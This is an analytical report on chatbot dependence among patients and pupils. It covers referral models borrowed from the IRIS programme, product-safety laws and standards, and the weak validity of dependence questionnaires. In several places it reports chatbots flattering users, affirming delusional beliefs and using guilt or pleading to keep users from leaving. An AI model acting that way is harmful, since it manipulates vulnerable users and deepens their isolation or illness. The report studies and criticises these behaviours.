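| | IRIS practices | Other practices | Adjusted ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosures of abuse in medical records | 641 | 236 | 3.1 |
| Referrals in medical records | 223 | 12 | 22.1 |
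| Referrals that the agencies logged | 278 | 40 | 6.6 |

According to the medical records, an IRIS practice made about nine referrals in the year, and a comparison practice made one every two years. The agencies' figures, from the University of Bristol's *Reducing domestic violence through IRIS, a training and support programme*, show a much smaller, sevenfold difference. They include women who contacted the agency themselves, and some doctors in the comparison practices may have made referrals without recording them. The sevenfold figure is safer to quote, and it is still far larger than the typical effects in the reviews of courses, feedback or prompts.

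The biggest change was in what happened after women disclosed abuse. IRIS practices recorded 35 referrals for every 100 recorded disclosures, and the other practices recorded five. This difference of about sevenfold was larger than the roughly threefold difference in disclosures, as one would expect if doctors had previously heard about abuse and not known what to do next.

### What the trial can't separate

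No group of practices received only the training or only the advocate, so the trial can't show which part of IRIS produced the effect. The researchers who collected the data knew which practices had the program, although an independent panel that did not know settled the doubtful cases. Part of the threefold rise in disclosures may also come from better record-keeping, because the researchers used codes from the pop-up template to find cases, and only the IRIS practices' records had those codes.

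Two later studies narrow down the explanation. *Improving the healthcare response to domestic violence and abuse* (Sohal, Feder and colleagues, 2020) followed five London boroughs for up to four years. Four paid for IRIS, while the fifth declined and instead offered clinicians an information session in community venues, with no prompt in the record and no named advocate. Referrals rose about thirtyfold in the IRIS boroughs, from a very low base, and did not rise in the fifth (ratio 0.95). The boroughs weren't randomly assigned, and the fifth had so few referrals that its estimate is very uncertain. Nearly half of its practices sent nobody to the session, which is a weakness of training that staff have to travel to.

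Sohal and colleagues had data on newly recorded cases of abuse for only one of the IRIS boroughs, where the number of cases rose by just 27%. Clinicians there sent far more women to the advocate, but they don't seem to have become much better at finding abuse, or at least at recording it.

The other study, *Disruption of a primary health care domestic violence and abuse service* (Panovska-Griffiths, Sohal and colleagues, 2020), looked at what happened when the service broke down. In one borough the advocate left and nobody replaced her for three months. The clinicians were still trained and could still refer patients, because her agency took the referrals. Referrals fell by an estimated 49% and then recovered almost fully. In another borough the funding stopped for about six months, and clinicians were told to use a different agency. Referrals fell by 70% and were still low when the data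 ended seven weeks after the service resumed.

This is the best evidence that the named person mattered, but it is not conclusive. Referrals had surged in both boroughs shortly before the disruptions, so some fall was likely anyway, and the estimates are imprecise (18% to 68% in the borough that lost its advocate). But forgotten training doesn't easily explain the drop, because the doctors started referring again once a new advocate took over.

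IRIS also shows the drawbacks of this approach for funders. A course is a single expense, but an advocate needs a salary every year. Panovska-Griffiths and colleagues note that a quarter of the areas that had taken up IRIS since 2010 no longer funded it. Funders also have little evidence on whether the women were safer afterwards, since none of these studies followed them.

### What a clinic would count

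A mental health clinic that wanted to make the same changes for chatbot dependence, starting with feedback, would have to decide what to count. Most clinics would find almost nothing about such dependence in their records.

Staff at a Danish psychiatric service rarely mentioned chatbots in their notes. Søren Dinesen Østergaard and his colleagues at Aarhus University searched the regional service's records for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. PsyPost reports that the service had treated nearly 54,000 patients between September 2022 and June 2025 and that staff had written more than ten million notes. According to Futurism, 181 of those notes mentioned chatbots. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have worsened the illness of 38 patients, or about seven in every 10,000.

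Østergaard told Healthcare in Europe that the study caught only "the tip of the iceberg", because it could find only what staff had written down. Mentions of harmful use rose over the period, and he thinks this was partly because staff became more aware of the technology.

That is good news about the staff, but it makes the figure useless for feedback. If mentions in a clinic doubled after a workshop, the director couldn't tell whether more patients had come to harm, therapists had asked more often, or therapists had just written more down. If a therapist's notes never contain the word "chatbot", she may not ask, may not record the answers, or may have no patients who use chatbots. Software that reads free text could find more of the entries, including those that only name a companion app, but it couldn't find conversations that nobody recorded.

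Hudon and colleagues point out that psychiatry has no widely adopted or standardized way of assessing patients' AI use. A clinic could work around this by adding one field to its intake form, with the options "not asked", "doesn't use AI for support or company", "does" and "does, with concerns". It could then easily calculate the share of new patients each therapist has asked.

The clinic would next need a standard, but no professional body seems to have set one, and it is not settled that therapists should ask everybody. Feedback can instead use the best performers as its benchmark. A therapist could learn that she asked 4 of her last 20 new patients while the two colleagues who ask most asked 17. She might reasonably reply that nobody has shown that asking 17 is better. A doctor who gets a report on kidney tests can't say that so easily, because a guideline recommends the test.

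Another difficulty is that small numbers make scores unreliable. If a therapist asks roughly half of her new patients, more or less at random, and sees 20 in a quarter, chance alone would put her score anywhere from 30% to 70% in 19 quarters out of 20. Over a year, with 80 patients, the range would still be about 39% to 61%. Her report could show a large improvement or decline when she had changed nothing. A family doctor who writes hundreds of prescriptions has much steadier figures.

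If the effect were typical, the gain would also be modest. In a clinic with 200 new patients a quarter, an increase of 2.7 to 6.2 percentage points means therapists would ask roughly 5 to 12 more patients. Adding the field to the form might do more than the feedback, since a blank box is a prompt. But a tired therapist can tick "doesn't use AI" without asking, which makes the record worse than an empty one. The IRIS template accompanied its box with four validated questions, but nobody has yet validated any for chatbots.

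The clinic should not count how many dependent patients each therapist finds. Without an agreed definition of dependence, a therapist could raise her score by applying the label more freely. How well a therapist responds when a patient like Callum says yes matters most, but it is hard to count. Cross and colleagues scored conversations about suicide using actors and trained raters, but few clinics could do that every quarter. A supervisor could also give feedback without a percentage by going over one such case in person with each therapist twice a year. That would be closer to the individual, face-to-face feedback that Cochrane associates with larger effects.

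### Who would take the referral

IRIS could connect doctors to domestic violence agencies because those agencies already existed. A doctor who finds a patient dependent on a chatbot has no equivalent agency to call, so the referral pathway would have to lead to someone who already works nearby.

In a clinic that could be one therapist who is interested in the subject, has a couple of days to read and train, and agrees to answer colleagues' questions. Most of the IRIS advocate's job would carry over. She taught the sessions, so clinicians had met her before they needed her, and they could phone her about a patient without making a formal referral. Evidence from other subjects gives this approach some support. *'It depends'*, an overview of 86 systematic reviews, cites a review which found that respected local colleagues probably get health professionals to follow recommendations more often,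 though the effect varies.

The pathway also needs a rule for who should not go to the interested therapist. *The Identification and Referral to Improve Safety Programme* explains that the advocate in IRIS dealt with women at moderate risk or below, while clinicians sent those at very high risk to a multi-agency conference. The equivalent rule for chatbots would send anyone who is suicidal or newly delusional straight to the usual crisis or psychiatric service, even if the chatbot seems to play a large part. The therapist would take the patients who are losing sleep and dropping their friends.

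Callum already has a therapist, so he doesn't need a new service. The social worker needs to pass on his mother's remark about two in the morning to that therapist. This requires the therapist's name and number in the family's file, the family's consent, and a line on the visit form for recording who else is helping. Any social work team could make these changes within a month. They would also help families whose troubles have nothing to do with AI, so they would be worth making even if fears about chatbots turned out to be exaggerated.

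The same reasoning applies to prompts. IRIS showed its pop-up only for patients with certain diagnoses. A family doctor's system could do the same for teenagers with insomnia or depression, and the prompt could say "ask about nights, including phones and chatbots". That question would also reveal gaming, gambling or a parent's drinking. The smoking result from Catalonia suggests that the prompt would lead to few extra conversations unless the doctor also had someone to pass the answer to.

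### Schools

The most important part of IRIS seems to be its named person. English schools already have one in the designated safeguarding lead, which puts them ahead of most clinics in this respect.

Unlike the IRIS advocate, who was an expert in domestic violence, a safeguarding lead covers everything from neglect to knife crime and may know no more about companion apps than the teacher does. She would need someone to call for advice, perhaps a clinician at the local mental health service. If she also gave the staff their safeguarding talk each September, they would at least have met her before they had anything awkward to report.

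Schools could use the prompt as well. A school probably already records late work, and perhaps dozing in class. If its software flagged any pupil whose punctuality or homework had got much worse since last year, the form tutor could get a message suggesting they ask the pupil privately about their evenings. The software would also flag many pupils with flu, new jobs or divorcing parents. A tutor who received twenty such messages a week would soon ignore them, so the threshold would need to be high.

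Each teacher reports too few concerns for percentages to be useful feedback. The safeguarding lead could instead tell staff each term how many concerns they had raised, how many involved AI, and roughly what happened next, without naming pupils. Teachers who report something often hear nothing more, because the lead has to keep the details confidential, and some may conclude that reporting is pointless. In a small school even a summary could identify a pupil, so the lead might have to give it only once a year or leave out the rarest cases.

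## The case for restraint and for acting on the products first

Even a yearly summary of AI concerns would take a safeguarding lead an afternoon that she might otherwise spend on a child who isn't being fed. Two groups think she shouldn't have to write one, for different reasons. Advocates of restraint doubt that the harms are common enough, or well enough understood, to justify new duties. Others think the harms are serious and come from the way companies build chatbots, so governments and companies should fix the products before asking teachers to look for students who have been harmed. Supporters of product rules would welcome a law that stopped Callum's app from messaging him at ten, while an advocate of restraint might ask for evidence that the messages hurt him.

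### Old alarms and new labels

In 1941 the American pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Clinicians don't treat radio addiction today, and advocates of restraint expect some of the current worries about chatbots to fade too.

Social media is a more recent example, but it fits the case for restraint less well. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, describes a review of over 80 syntheses and key studies of digital technology and teenagers. The review found a small negative correlation with well-being and much poor research. Yet its author and colleagues later told the UK government that extreme harm to some children was reason enough for a policy response. A product can hurt a few people badly even when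 its average effect is small. The history of false alarms is therefore a better reason to doubt claims about most users than to doubt a particular patient.

The worry about labels is that they turn ordinary use into illness. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* describes how some researchers define chatbot dependence using criteria borrowed from behavioral addictions. These include salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts), tolerance (the person needs more of it) and withdrawal (the person feels bad without it). Someone who has just fallen in love would show all of them. Whether they indicate illness depends on how the rest of the person's life has changed, which a questionnaire may not pick up.

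A label can also point to the wrong cause. Montag and Becker (2026), in *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?*, argue that mental illness develops from an interaction of genes and environment, so explanations that blame AI alone are inadequate. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, reviews the research without proposing a formal diagnosis. If Callum's therapist wrote "chatbot dependence" in his notes, the next clinician might try to get him off the app and never ask about his father.

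Many people also say that chatbots help them, and Callum himself thinks the summer would have been worse without the app. JCOTS cites studies in which users became less lonely, depressed or anxious, and a survey in which nearly 40% of teenagers who used AI companions said they had carried social skills over into real life. Most of the studies were small and lasted days or weeks. In a study of chatbots built to treat mental health conditions, patients were better after two months, but the benefit was negligible by three. The evidence of benefit is weak, but much of the evidence of harm is weak for the same reasons.

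Asking also takes time. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and spends 30 seconds asking each about chatbots uses ten minutes, or two-thirds of one of Shpiner's 15-minute visits. That time could just as well go to questions about alcohol, falls, guns and violence at home, several of which are better supported by evidence.

### The gaming disorder precedent

Psychiatry had a similar argument about video games. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association listed "internet gaming disorder" in its diagnostic manual as a condition that needed further study. The World Health Organization then proposed a full diagnosis. About two dozen researchers, led by the games scholar Espen Aarseth, published an open letter against it. They argued that the research was poor, that the criteria drew too heavily on those for gambling and drug use, and that experts did not agree on the symptoms. They feared a moral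 panic in which doctors would diagnose healthy children and parents would treat a normal hobby as a disease. Supporters replied that clinics were already seeing people who had lost their schooling or their jobs because of gaming, and that these people struggled to get treatment without a diagnosis.

The WHO's member states adopted the diagnosis of gaming disorder in 2019, and it took effect in January 2022. The definition is narrower than critics had feared, because it requires more than long hours of play. The person must have lost control over gaming, put it ahead of other interests and carried on despite the harm, with serious damage to daily life. This pattern must normally last at least a year.

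Later events partly support both sides. England's National Health Service opened a specialist clinic in 2019, and it has had only hundreds of patients in a country where most children play games. That doesn't look like mass diagnosis of a hobby, although nobody can easily count the children whom a doctor or parent has wrongly called addicts. Estimates of how many players have the disorder still vary severalfold with the questionnaire, as the critics predicted. China limited minors to three hours of online gaming in a normal week in 2021, but the diagnosis probably wasn't the reason, because China had begun restricting their play long before the WHO acted.

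I think the precedent favors delaying a diagnosis over refusing one. Six years passed between the 2013 listing and the WHO's decision, and in that time the definition came to exclude people who merely play a lot. During a similar wait for chatbot dependence, people like Callum would still need help, but a therapist can help him with his sleep and his grief without diagnosing dependence.

The gaming precedent applies to fewer AI-related harms than advocates of restraint sometimes suggest. Chatbots can agree with a user who believes his mother is poisoning him, which games do not do. The worry about medicalizing a hobby does not apply to a girl whose classmates have made a fake nude of her, and clinicians do not need a new diagnosis to act when a patient is suicidal. Restraint is a reasonable position on dependence but a poor one on most of the other harms.

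### Changing the product

Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026), by Allen Frances and the writer Noorily, warns that agreeable chatbots can reinforce psychotic beliefs, suicidal feelings and eating disorders. The warning is somewhat surprising from Frances, who led the work on an earlier edition of the American diagnostic manual and has spent much of his career since then attacking psychiatry for diagnosing too many people. The recommendations are mostly about products, and include strong age protections, openness about what companies store, and regular reminders from the chatbot that it isn't human.

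The argument for acting on the products first is partly about scale. Professionals see people one at a time, often after months of trouble, whereas a design change reaches every user the day the company makes it. OpenAI estimates that roughly 490,000 of its users are in acute crisis each week. Even if ChatGPT caused few of these crises, a design change that prevented one in fifty would spare nearly 10,000 people a week, and none of them would have to wait for an appointment. Companies can also move quickly, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-5 steadier in long conversations within two months.

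The evidence that design matters has also improved. JCOTS describes an experiment that assigned 3,000 people to different kinds of chatbot. Those whose chatbot affirmed them uncritically came to find dealing with other people more effortful and less satisfying. Because the researchers assigned the chatbots, lonely people choosing flattering ones can't explain this result. The experiment does not show that flattery causes dependence or delusions, and JCOTS concedes that little evidence yet ties design features to harm across whole populations.

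JCOTS recommends that Virginia regulate chatbots' design features, not their content, and that it cover all chatbots, however companies market them. It cites a survey in which British teenagers' favorite "companion" was ChatGPT. The UK's AI Security Institute found that only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used a product sold for companionship, so a rule confined to companion apps would miss most of this use. Companion apps do seem to be worse, though. When researchers posed as adolescents in a crisis, general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion chatbots 22% of the time.

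JCOTS suggests giving every user a break reminder every two hours, a summary of time spent, and a way to leave without the chatbot using guilt or pleading to keep them. The default version would flatter less and avoid posing as a person, and users would need an account to switch on romantic or intimate features. Minors' accounts would keep no memory between chats unless a parent loosened the settings. JCOTS also grants that the same features can help people. Follow-up questions teach users what a chatbot can do, and a warm tone can make it easier to think aloud.

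### England's standards for school products

The most detailed official attempt at such rules is the Department for Education's *Generative AI: product safety standards* (2026). The department first published the standards in January 2025 and, on 19 January 2026, added four parts on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. Chantler-Hicks's *AI used in schools should detect signs of learner distress* quotes the education secretary, Bridget Phillipson, as saying the aim was "to get ahead of emerging harms".

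The standards ask suppliers of pupils' AI tools to do the following, among other things:

- Avoid phrases such as "I think", and avoid names or avatars that suggest a person, except in short role-play for a lesson.
- Never tell a pupil that no one else will understand, and don't draw out personal feelings.
- Set time limits that only a teacher can override, and don't change tone or keep asking questions when a pupil tries to leave.
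- Avoid flattery, guilt and pressure to conform.
- Watch for signs of distress, such as a spike in use at night or repeated refusal to end a session, and alert the safeguarding lead to worrying patterns.

If Callum spent his nights talking to a homework tool that met these standards, it would cut him off, and the safeguarding lead would hear about it. She would also hear about many other pupils, because the standards count any reference to depression or psychosis as a sign of distress. A pupil revising for a psychology exam could set off an alert. Product rules of this kind give professionals more cases to judge, and earlier.

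The standards are expectations, not law, although some overlap with legal duties on data and online safety. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies (2026) calls the changes significant but suspects that many of the tools schools were using or trying out did not yet meet the standards. The larger limitation is that the standards apply only to educational products, which excludes Callum's companion app.

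### Laws on companion chatbots

American states have gone further by binding the companies that make these apps available. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve states' laws, of which only New York's, California's and Hawaii's are in force. The other nine take effect in 2027, Oregon's and Washington's on 1 January (Future of Privacy Forum, *The Rest of the West*). California (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*) and New York (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*) have since passed stricter laws for minors.

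| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York, 2025 | In force | Tell users they are talking to AI; detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help |
| California, SB 243 | In force | The same, plus break reminders every three hours and limits on sexual content for known minors |
| Hawaii | In force | Disclosure, protections for minors, and "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts |
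| Nine other states | Start in 2027 | Disclosure and crisis protocols, with extra protections for minors in all but Rhode Island |
| New York, new law | Starts 1 January 2027 | Bans a dozen "unsafe" companion features for under-18s |
| California, Adam's Law | Starts 1 January 2027, most duties from 1 July | Age checks or child protections for everyone; risk assessments and independent audits; memory and push notifications off by default for children |

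The laws in force now would do little for Callum. If he lives in California and the company knows his age, he would get a break reminder after three hours, around two in the morning, when he is about to stop anyway. From July, under Adam's Law, the ten o'clock message and the chatbot's memory of previous nights would be off by default. These are the features his therapist would most like to change. But Callum is seventeen, and by July he may be eighteen and too old for the law to cover him.

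New York's penalties are heavier. Levy reports that the attorney general can sue for damages and seek to have a chatbot shut down and its data destroyed. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, adds that companies must check ages by several methods, including at least one that does not rely on government identification.

Court challenges could delay or narrow these laws. In November the trade group NetChoice sued New York over a law that makes websites show warnings, arguing that the state cannot force companies to speak for it (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). That case concerns social media, and nobody appears to have challenged a chatbot law yet. JCOTS notes an unresolved dispute over whether the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech.

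### What sends people to chatbots

Shpiner thinks warnings about accuracy are correct but don't address why people ask chatbots. "The attraction is not that the tool is wise but that it is available," he wrote. If he is right, warnings won't reduce the demand, and a patient who can't see a doctor for three weeks will keep asking the chatbot.

The figures support him only in part. In KFF's March poll, as reported by Patient Care Online, about one in five people who used AI for health said they couldn't get an appointment or had no regular provider, and a similar share had trouble affording care. Larger shares wanted a quick answer, information before a visit, or privacy. More appointments would not help most of them much, since an appointment doesn't provide an immediate answer at night or spare people the embarrassment of asking someone in person.

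People who turn to chatbots for emotional support may be short of company more than care. Frances and Noorily blame loneliness for the popularity of companion chatbots and note that a third of American adults feel isolated. Callum sees a therapist for 45 minutes a fortnight, but he probably spends more than thirty hours with the chatbot in the same period.

Shpiner would meet patients' demand for AI instead of warning them against it. He imagines a practice that offers its own AI service and has staff read patients' questions the next day, much as an emergency department nurse checks on patients who have gone home. Staff might catch a dangerous symptom this way, but clinicians would have another inbox to check, and the service would not suit people who went to a chatbot for privacy.

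The argument counts against product rules as well as warnings. When Character.AI, a companion app, limited and then ended open-ended chats for minors, young users filled its forums with panic and grief about losing "the only 'person' who listens". Supporters of the ban could read that as evidence of how attached these users had become. Either way, the teenagers were still lonely afterward, and a teacher or counselor who knew about the change was better placed to notice than the company.

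### What product rules leave undone

Even good rules take a long time to pass. Virginia's legislature sent two chatbot bills for study in its 2026 session, and the study recommends introducing legislation again. Enforcement is also uncertain, because attorneys general are short of staff and JCOTS says Virginia has no agency with the expertise to carry out an AI law.

Rules also miss some products. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that most of the laws exempt systems whose main purpose isn't companionship, as well as AI features built into video games. Determined teenagers can get round age checks. David Zendle and colleagues analyzed more than seven billion hours of play and found no sign that China's 2019 limits on minors' playing time had reduced heavy gaming. Their data didn't separate children from adults, which could hide an effect, but the result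 gives little reason to assume that a time limit works just because a law requires it.

Changing a product does not help the people it has already harmed. If Callum's app shut down tomorrow, he would still be sleeping badly and his father would still be dead. Professionals also supply some of the evidence that product rules depend on. JCOTS wants Virginia's mental health department to collect data from the state's local mental health agencies on crises linked to digital harms. Staff at those agencies can report such a link only if they have asked about it.

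The argument for acting on products first is persuasive about where the largest gains are, but much less persuasive as a reason for therapists to wait. Chatbot laws and patient care are mostly handled by different people, and neither group has to stop for the other. The two efforts do compete for public money, so a legislature has to choose between them when it sets a budget.

### What would change their minds

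Advocates of restraint should give way if a trial showed that asking patients about chatbots helps them. Researchers could randomly assign clinics to ask every patient or to carry on as usual, then compare the patients' sleep and daily lives six months later and count how many had acquired a label they didn't need. Researchers could also recruit heavy users willing to cut back and randomly assign them to do so for a month or to carry on as usual. If those who cut back slept better and saw more people, it would be hard to maintain that their use was only a symptom of some other problem.

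The case for acting on products first can soon be tested too, because the state laws start at different times and many states have none. If by the end of 2028 teenagers in states with strict laws use chatbots at night as much as teenagers elsewhere, or have moved to products the laws don't cover, the money would be better spent on therapists and school counselors. The access-to-care argument would weaken if people who can see a clinician within days rely on chatbots as heavily as those who can't. Comparing the states requires companies' usage records, most of which the companies have so far kept private.

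## Is unhealthy chatbot dependence defined well enough to teach and screen for?

Any trial of asking patients about chatbots, or of cutting back on them, needs a way to tell people who depend on a chatbot from people who merely like it, and so does anyone training school staff to recognize dependence. Supporters of training and routine questions tend to assume that professionals will recognize dependence once they hear about it, while advocates of restraint doubt that researchers know what they are looking for. Both have a point, because a definition can be good enough for a conversation with Callum but too loose for a test given to his whole year.

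### Addicted, attached or delegating

Researchers use "dependence" on chatbots to mean at least three things. Some mean addiction, in which a person can't cut down, feels bad without the chatbot and keeps using it even when work or sleep suffers. Others mean emotional attachment. Still others mean delegation, as when a student has an AI write every essay plan until she can no longer write one herself. Of the 37 studies in the scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, several treat dependence and addiction as synonyms, and one calls dependence the milder of the two.

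Treuer and Incze argue for treating unhealthy chatbot dependence as an addiction. They say that people can become addicted to an activity without any drug, and that a chatbot that seems attentive and remembers the conversation makes using a tool something like a relationship. The scoping reviewers accept that some users show tolerance and withdrawal, but object to relying on addiction criteria alone. Psychiatrists wrote those criteria for activities like machine gambling, where the machine doesn't respond to the player's mood. A checklist built on them can easily miss a person who has come to prefer the chatbot to other people.

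In psychology, attachment has a stricter meaning than fondness. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues that went back to the classic theory, in which an attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, explores the world more confidently because they are there, and suffers when separated from them. The reviewers concluded that the 12 studies they examined did not establish either true attachment or a distinct addiction. Their set of studies isn't exhaustive, partly because they lost the records of their first search and had to reconstruct it.

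Callum fits some of this. He goes to the app when he is upset about his father, and he was frantic the evening it went down. But nothing suggests that the app makes him bolder in the rest of his life, and he has left the one group where he met people in the same position.

The same behavior can also support either theory. When the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users on a Reddit forum described grief, anger and loss. Vasiliu compares these reactions to withdrawal. An attachment theorist would call them separation distress. Callum's therapist, who hears about bereavement every day, might just call them grief.

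Delegating work to AI can also harm learning. In one experiment in the scoping review, students who had worked with AI did notably worse at problem-solving and coding once they had to work without it. That should worry a teacher, but it is a learning problem that calls for practice, not therapy. The reviewers also note that much of what researchers label dependence may be no worse than relying on a calculator or a search engine. They consider reliance, habit and even attachment a problem only if these lead to real impairment, loss of control or distress.

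Most proposed definitions come close to that position, though not always consistently. Vasiliu arranges the terms as a pyramid, with problematic use at the bottom, dependence above it and addiction at the top. But he defines problematic use by impairment or distress and says that dependence need not involve any clear impairment, so someone could apparently be dependent without meeting the definition of problematic use.

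His provisional criteria are more useful. They are failed attempts to cut down, damage to studies, work or social life, using the chatbot to manage one's mood, and continuing despite knowing that it does harm. Apart from the one about mood, they resemble the definition of gaming disorder, but without its usual requirement that the pattern last a year. Callum clearly meets the mood criterion and probably the one about damage, since he sleeps five hours a night. He doesn't meet the last criterion because he doesn't think the app harms him. Nobody knows whether he could cut down, because he hasn't tried.

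That result is untidy for a diagnosis but a good basis for a lesson. Trainers could already teach the four criteria, with a warning that they are tentative, and a therapist who had learned them would know what to ask Callum next. The lesson would remain mostly useful if researchers later changed the definition, because sleep, schoolwork and friends matter under any definition. Trainers should not teach that a certain number of hours amounts to dependence. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man whose sleep and work both suffered even though he spent about two hours a day, less than Callum does, with five virtual lovers he had created in ChatGPT.

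### How researchers have measured it

The studies in the scoping review are a weak basis for anything more ambitious. Most are cross-sectional, meaning researchers questioned people once and looked for patterns in the answers. Four of these found that depressed people score higher on chatbot dependence, but this kind of study can't show whether the depression or the chatbot use came first. Almost all of the 37 studies relied on questionnaires. Seventeen came from China, and 20 sampled university students, whose academic pressure and reasons for using AI are unusual.

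The questionnaires also differ in what they measure. Some researchers wrote their own, and others adapted scales for social media, smartphones or computers. One team borrowed seven items from a scale for fast food addiction. Eight studies aimed to examine emotional dependence, and five of them measured it with addiction scales. Another study used a single score that combined losing control over ChatGPT, regarding it as an intimate friend, and always preferring it for finding information. A healthy person could always prefer ChatGPT for finding information because it is quick.

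Vasiliu counts at least seven questionnaires. The table compares two of them with one he does not include, a 20-item scale for Chinese students.

| | Items | Tested on | What the items cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 11, each rated 1 to 4 | 1,040 Taiwanese adults | Preoccupation, loss of control, impairment |
| Conversational AI dependence scale | 20, each rated 1 to 6 | 687 Chinese college students | Loss of control, withdrawal, mood, negative effects |
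| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale (Spanish version) | 8, each rated 1 to 7 | 200 university students in Paraguay | Trust in answers, compulsive use, difficulty without it |

The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale follows the DSM's proposed criteria for internet gaming disorder. In a Taiwanese sample, people scored higher if they used ChatGPT for longer or were more depressed, and men scored higher than women. A Turkish team later tested the same 11 items on 391 adults.

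To develop the 20-item scale, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, asked 64 students to rate their own dependence from 1 to 9 and interviewed the 31 who scored above the already high average of 7.88. From these interviews and from older questionnaires about phones, games and social media, they wrote 51 statements in eight groups. After another 547 students rated the statements, the researchers cut the list to 20 under four headings using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers rise and fall together.

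The two groups most specific to AI, "virtual intimacy" and "cognitive outsourcing" (letting the AI do one's thinking), did not keep their own headings. Chen and colleagues had criticized earlier scales for neglecting cognitive outsourcing, so their method may have led them back toward the older idea of internet addiction.

The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale is the shortest of the three. *Beyond Overlap* gives a sample item about finding it hard to limit one's time with chatbots. It uses a version that a Turkish validation had cut to six items, so two studies that name the same scale may not have asked the same questions. Barrios, Torales and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, tested the Spanish version in Paraguay. Students with signs of anxiety scored slightly higher, but the link disappeared once the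 researchers allowed for differences such as age and field of study. They found no link with depression. These results suggest that the scale measures how much students rely on chatbots, which may have little to do with their well-being. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* also treats the scores as a degree of reliance, not as evidence of addiction.

### Reliability, validity and cut-offs

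A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results. Researchers check whether people score about the same when they answer twice, and whether the items agree with each other. They usually report agreement between items as Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1, and by convention treat anything above about 0.7 as acceptable. Barrios and colleagues found an alpha of 0.83, and the four headings of the Chinese scale ranged from 0.88 to 0.94. These are good figures, but they don't show that a questionnaire can identify people in trouble, because eight differently worded questions about shoe size would also have a high alpha.

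*Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version* (2026) shows how researchers raise a scale's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to its items agree. The paper covers the LLM-D12, which scores practical and emotional reliance on AI separately. One emotional item didn't fit with the others, and removing it raised the alpha for that part from 0.81 to 0.88. The remaining answers agreed more closely, but the change didn't show whether high scorers were worse off. Separate scores are still an advantage over most other scales, because a student who can't start an essay without AI and a boy who can't sleep without it would get different results.

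A test is valid if it measures what its makers say it measures. Chen and colleagues compared their scale with questionnaires on social media addiction, loneliness and insecure attachment. Its correlation with social media addiction was 0.51, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. That is some evidence of validity, but it partly reflects that people who agree with one list of worrying statements also agree with another. Vasiliu warns of circularity, since researchers who base a questionnaire on addiction criteria will find people who look addicted whether or not chatbots are addictive.

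To screen people, a school or clinic also needs a cut-off, the score at which it starts treating someone as a possible case. The PHQ-2, a two-question depression screen that Barrios and colleagues gave their students, has a good one. People rate how often they have felt low and lost interest in things over the past two weeks, for a total of 0 to 6, and a score of 3 or more counts as positive. At that cut-off, the screen picks up about 83% of people with major depression (its sensitivity) and correctly clears about 92% of people without it (its specificity). Researchers could calculate these percentages because depression already had a definition that clinicians could apply in an interview, so they could check the scores against the interview results.

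Chatbot dependence has no such standard, and the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale, which is scored from 8 to 56, has no clinical cut-off. A counselor who called in every pupil scoring above 40 would be using an arbitrary threshold, and she could not know how many dependent pupils she had missed.

A reliable questionnaire can also be consistently wrong about a particular person. Callum believes he can stop whenever he likes, so he would disagree with the statement about controlling his time both now and next month.

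### What a good test would do with a rare problem

Suppose someone solves all of this and produces a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which would be very good for a short questionnaire. Its usefulness would still depend on how common the problem is. The table shows what would happen if 10,000 people took the test.

| | 15 of the 10,000 affected | 1,000 of the 10,000 affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
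| Affected people flagged | 13 or 14 | 900 |
| Unaffected people flagged | About 1,000 | 900 |
| Share of those flagged who are affected | About 1 in 75 | 1 in 2 |

If 15 of 10,000 people are affected, a test that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else will flag 13 or 14 people who have the problem and about 1,000 who don't. If each flagged person needed a half-hour conversation, staff would spend about 500 hours to find those 13 or 14. If 1,000 of the 10,000 were affected, half of the people flagged would have the problem.

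If unhealthy chatbot dependence is rare, a screening test would need a specificity of nearly 99.9% for half of its positive results to be correct. The PHQ-2 reaches 92% for depression, a condition psychiatrists have been defining for decades.

The figure of 15 in 10,000 comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that this amounts to 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI looks for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, which is close to most definitions of dependence. But it looks for these signs in conversations, without interviewing or diagnosing the users. OpenAI warned that the estimate might change materially as its methods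 improved. It also made the same point about rare conditions, comparing its detection problem to a medical test that flags more healthy people than sick ones.

The true rate could well be higher. OpenAI's figure covers a single week in 2025 and leaves out companion apps, which are designed to foster attachment. It may also miss users who are deeply attached but write nothing that shows it. If the rate were ten times as high, the same test would flag about 135 affected people and 985 others, so about one flagged person in eight would have the problem, instead of one in 75. A school would still spend most of its effort on pupils who did not have it.

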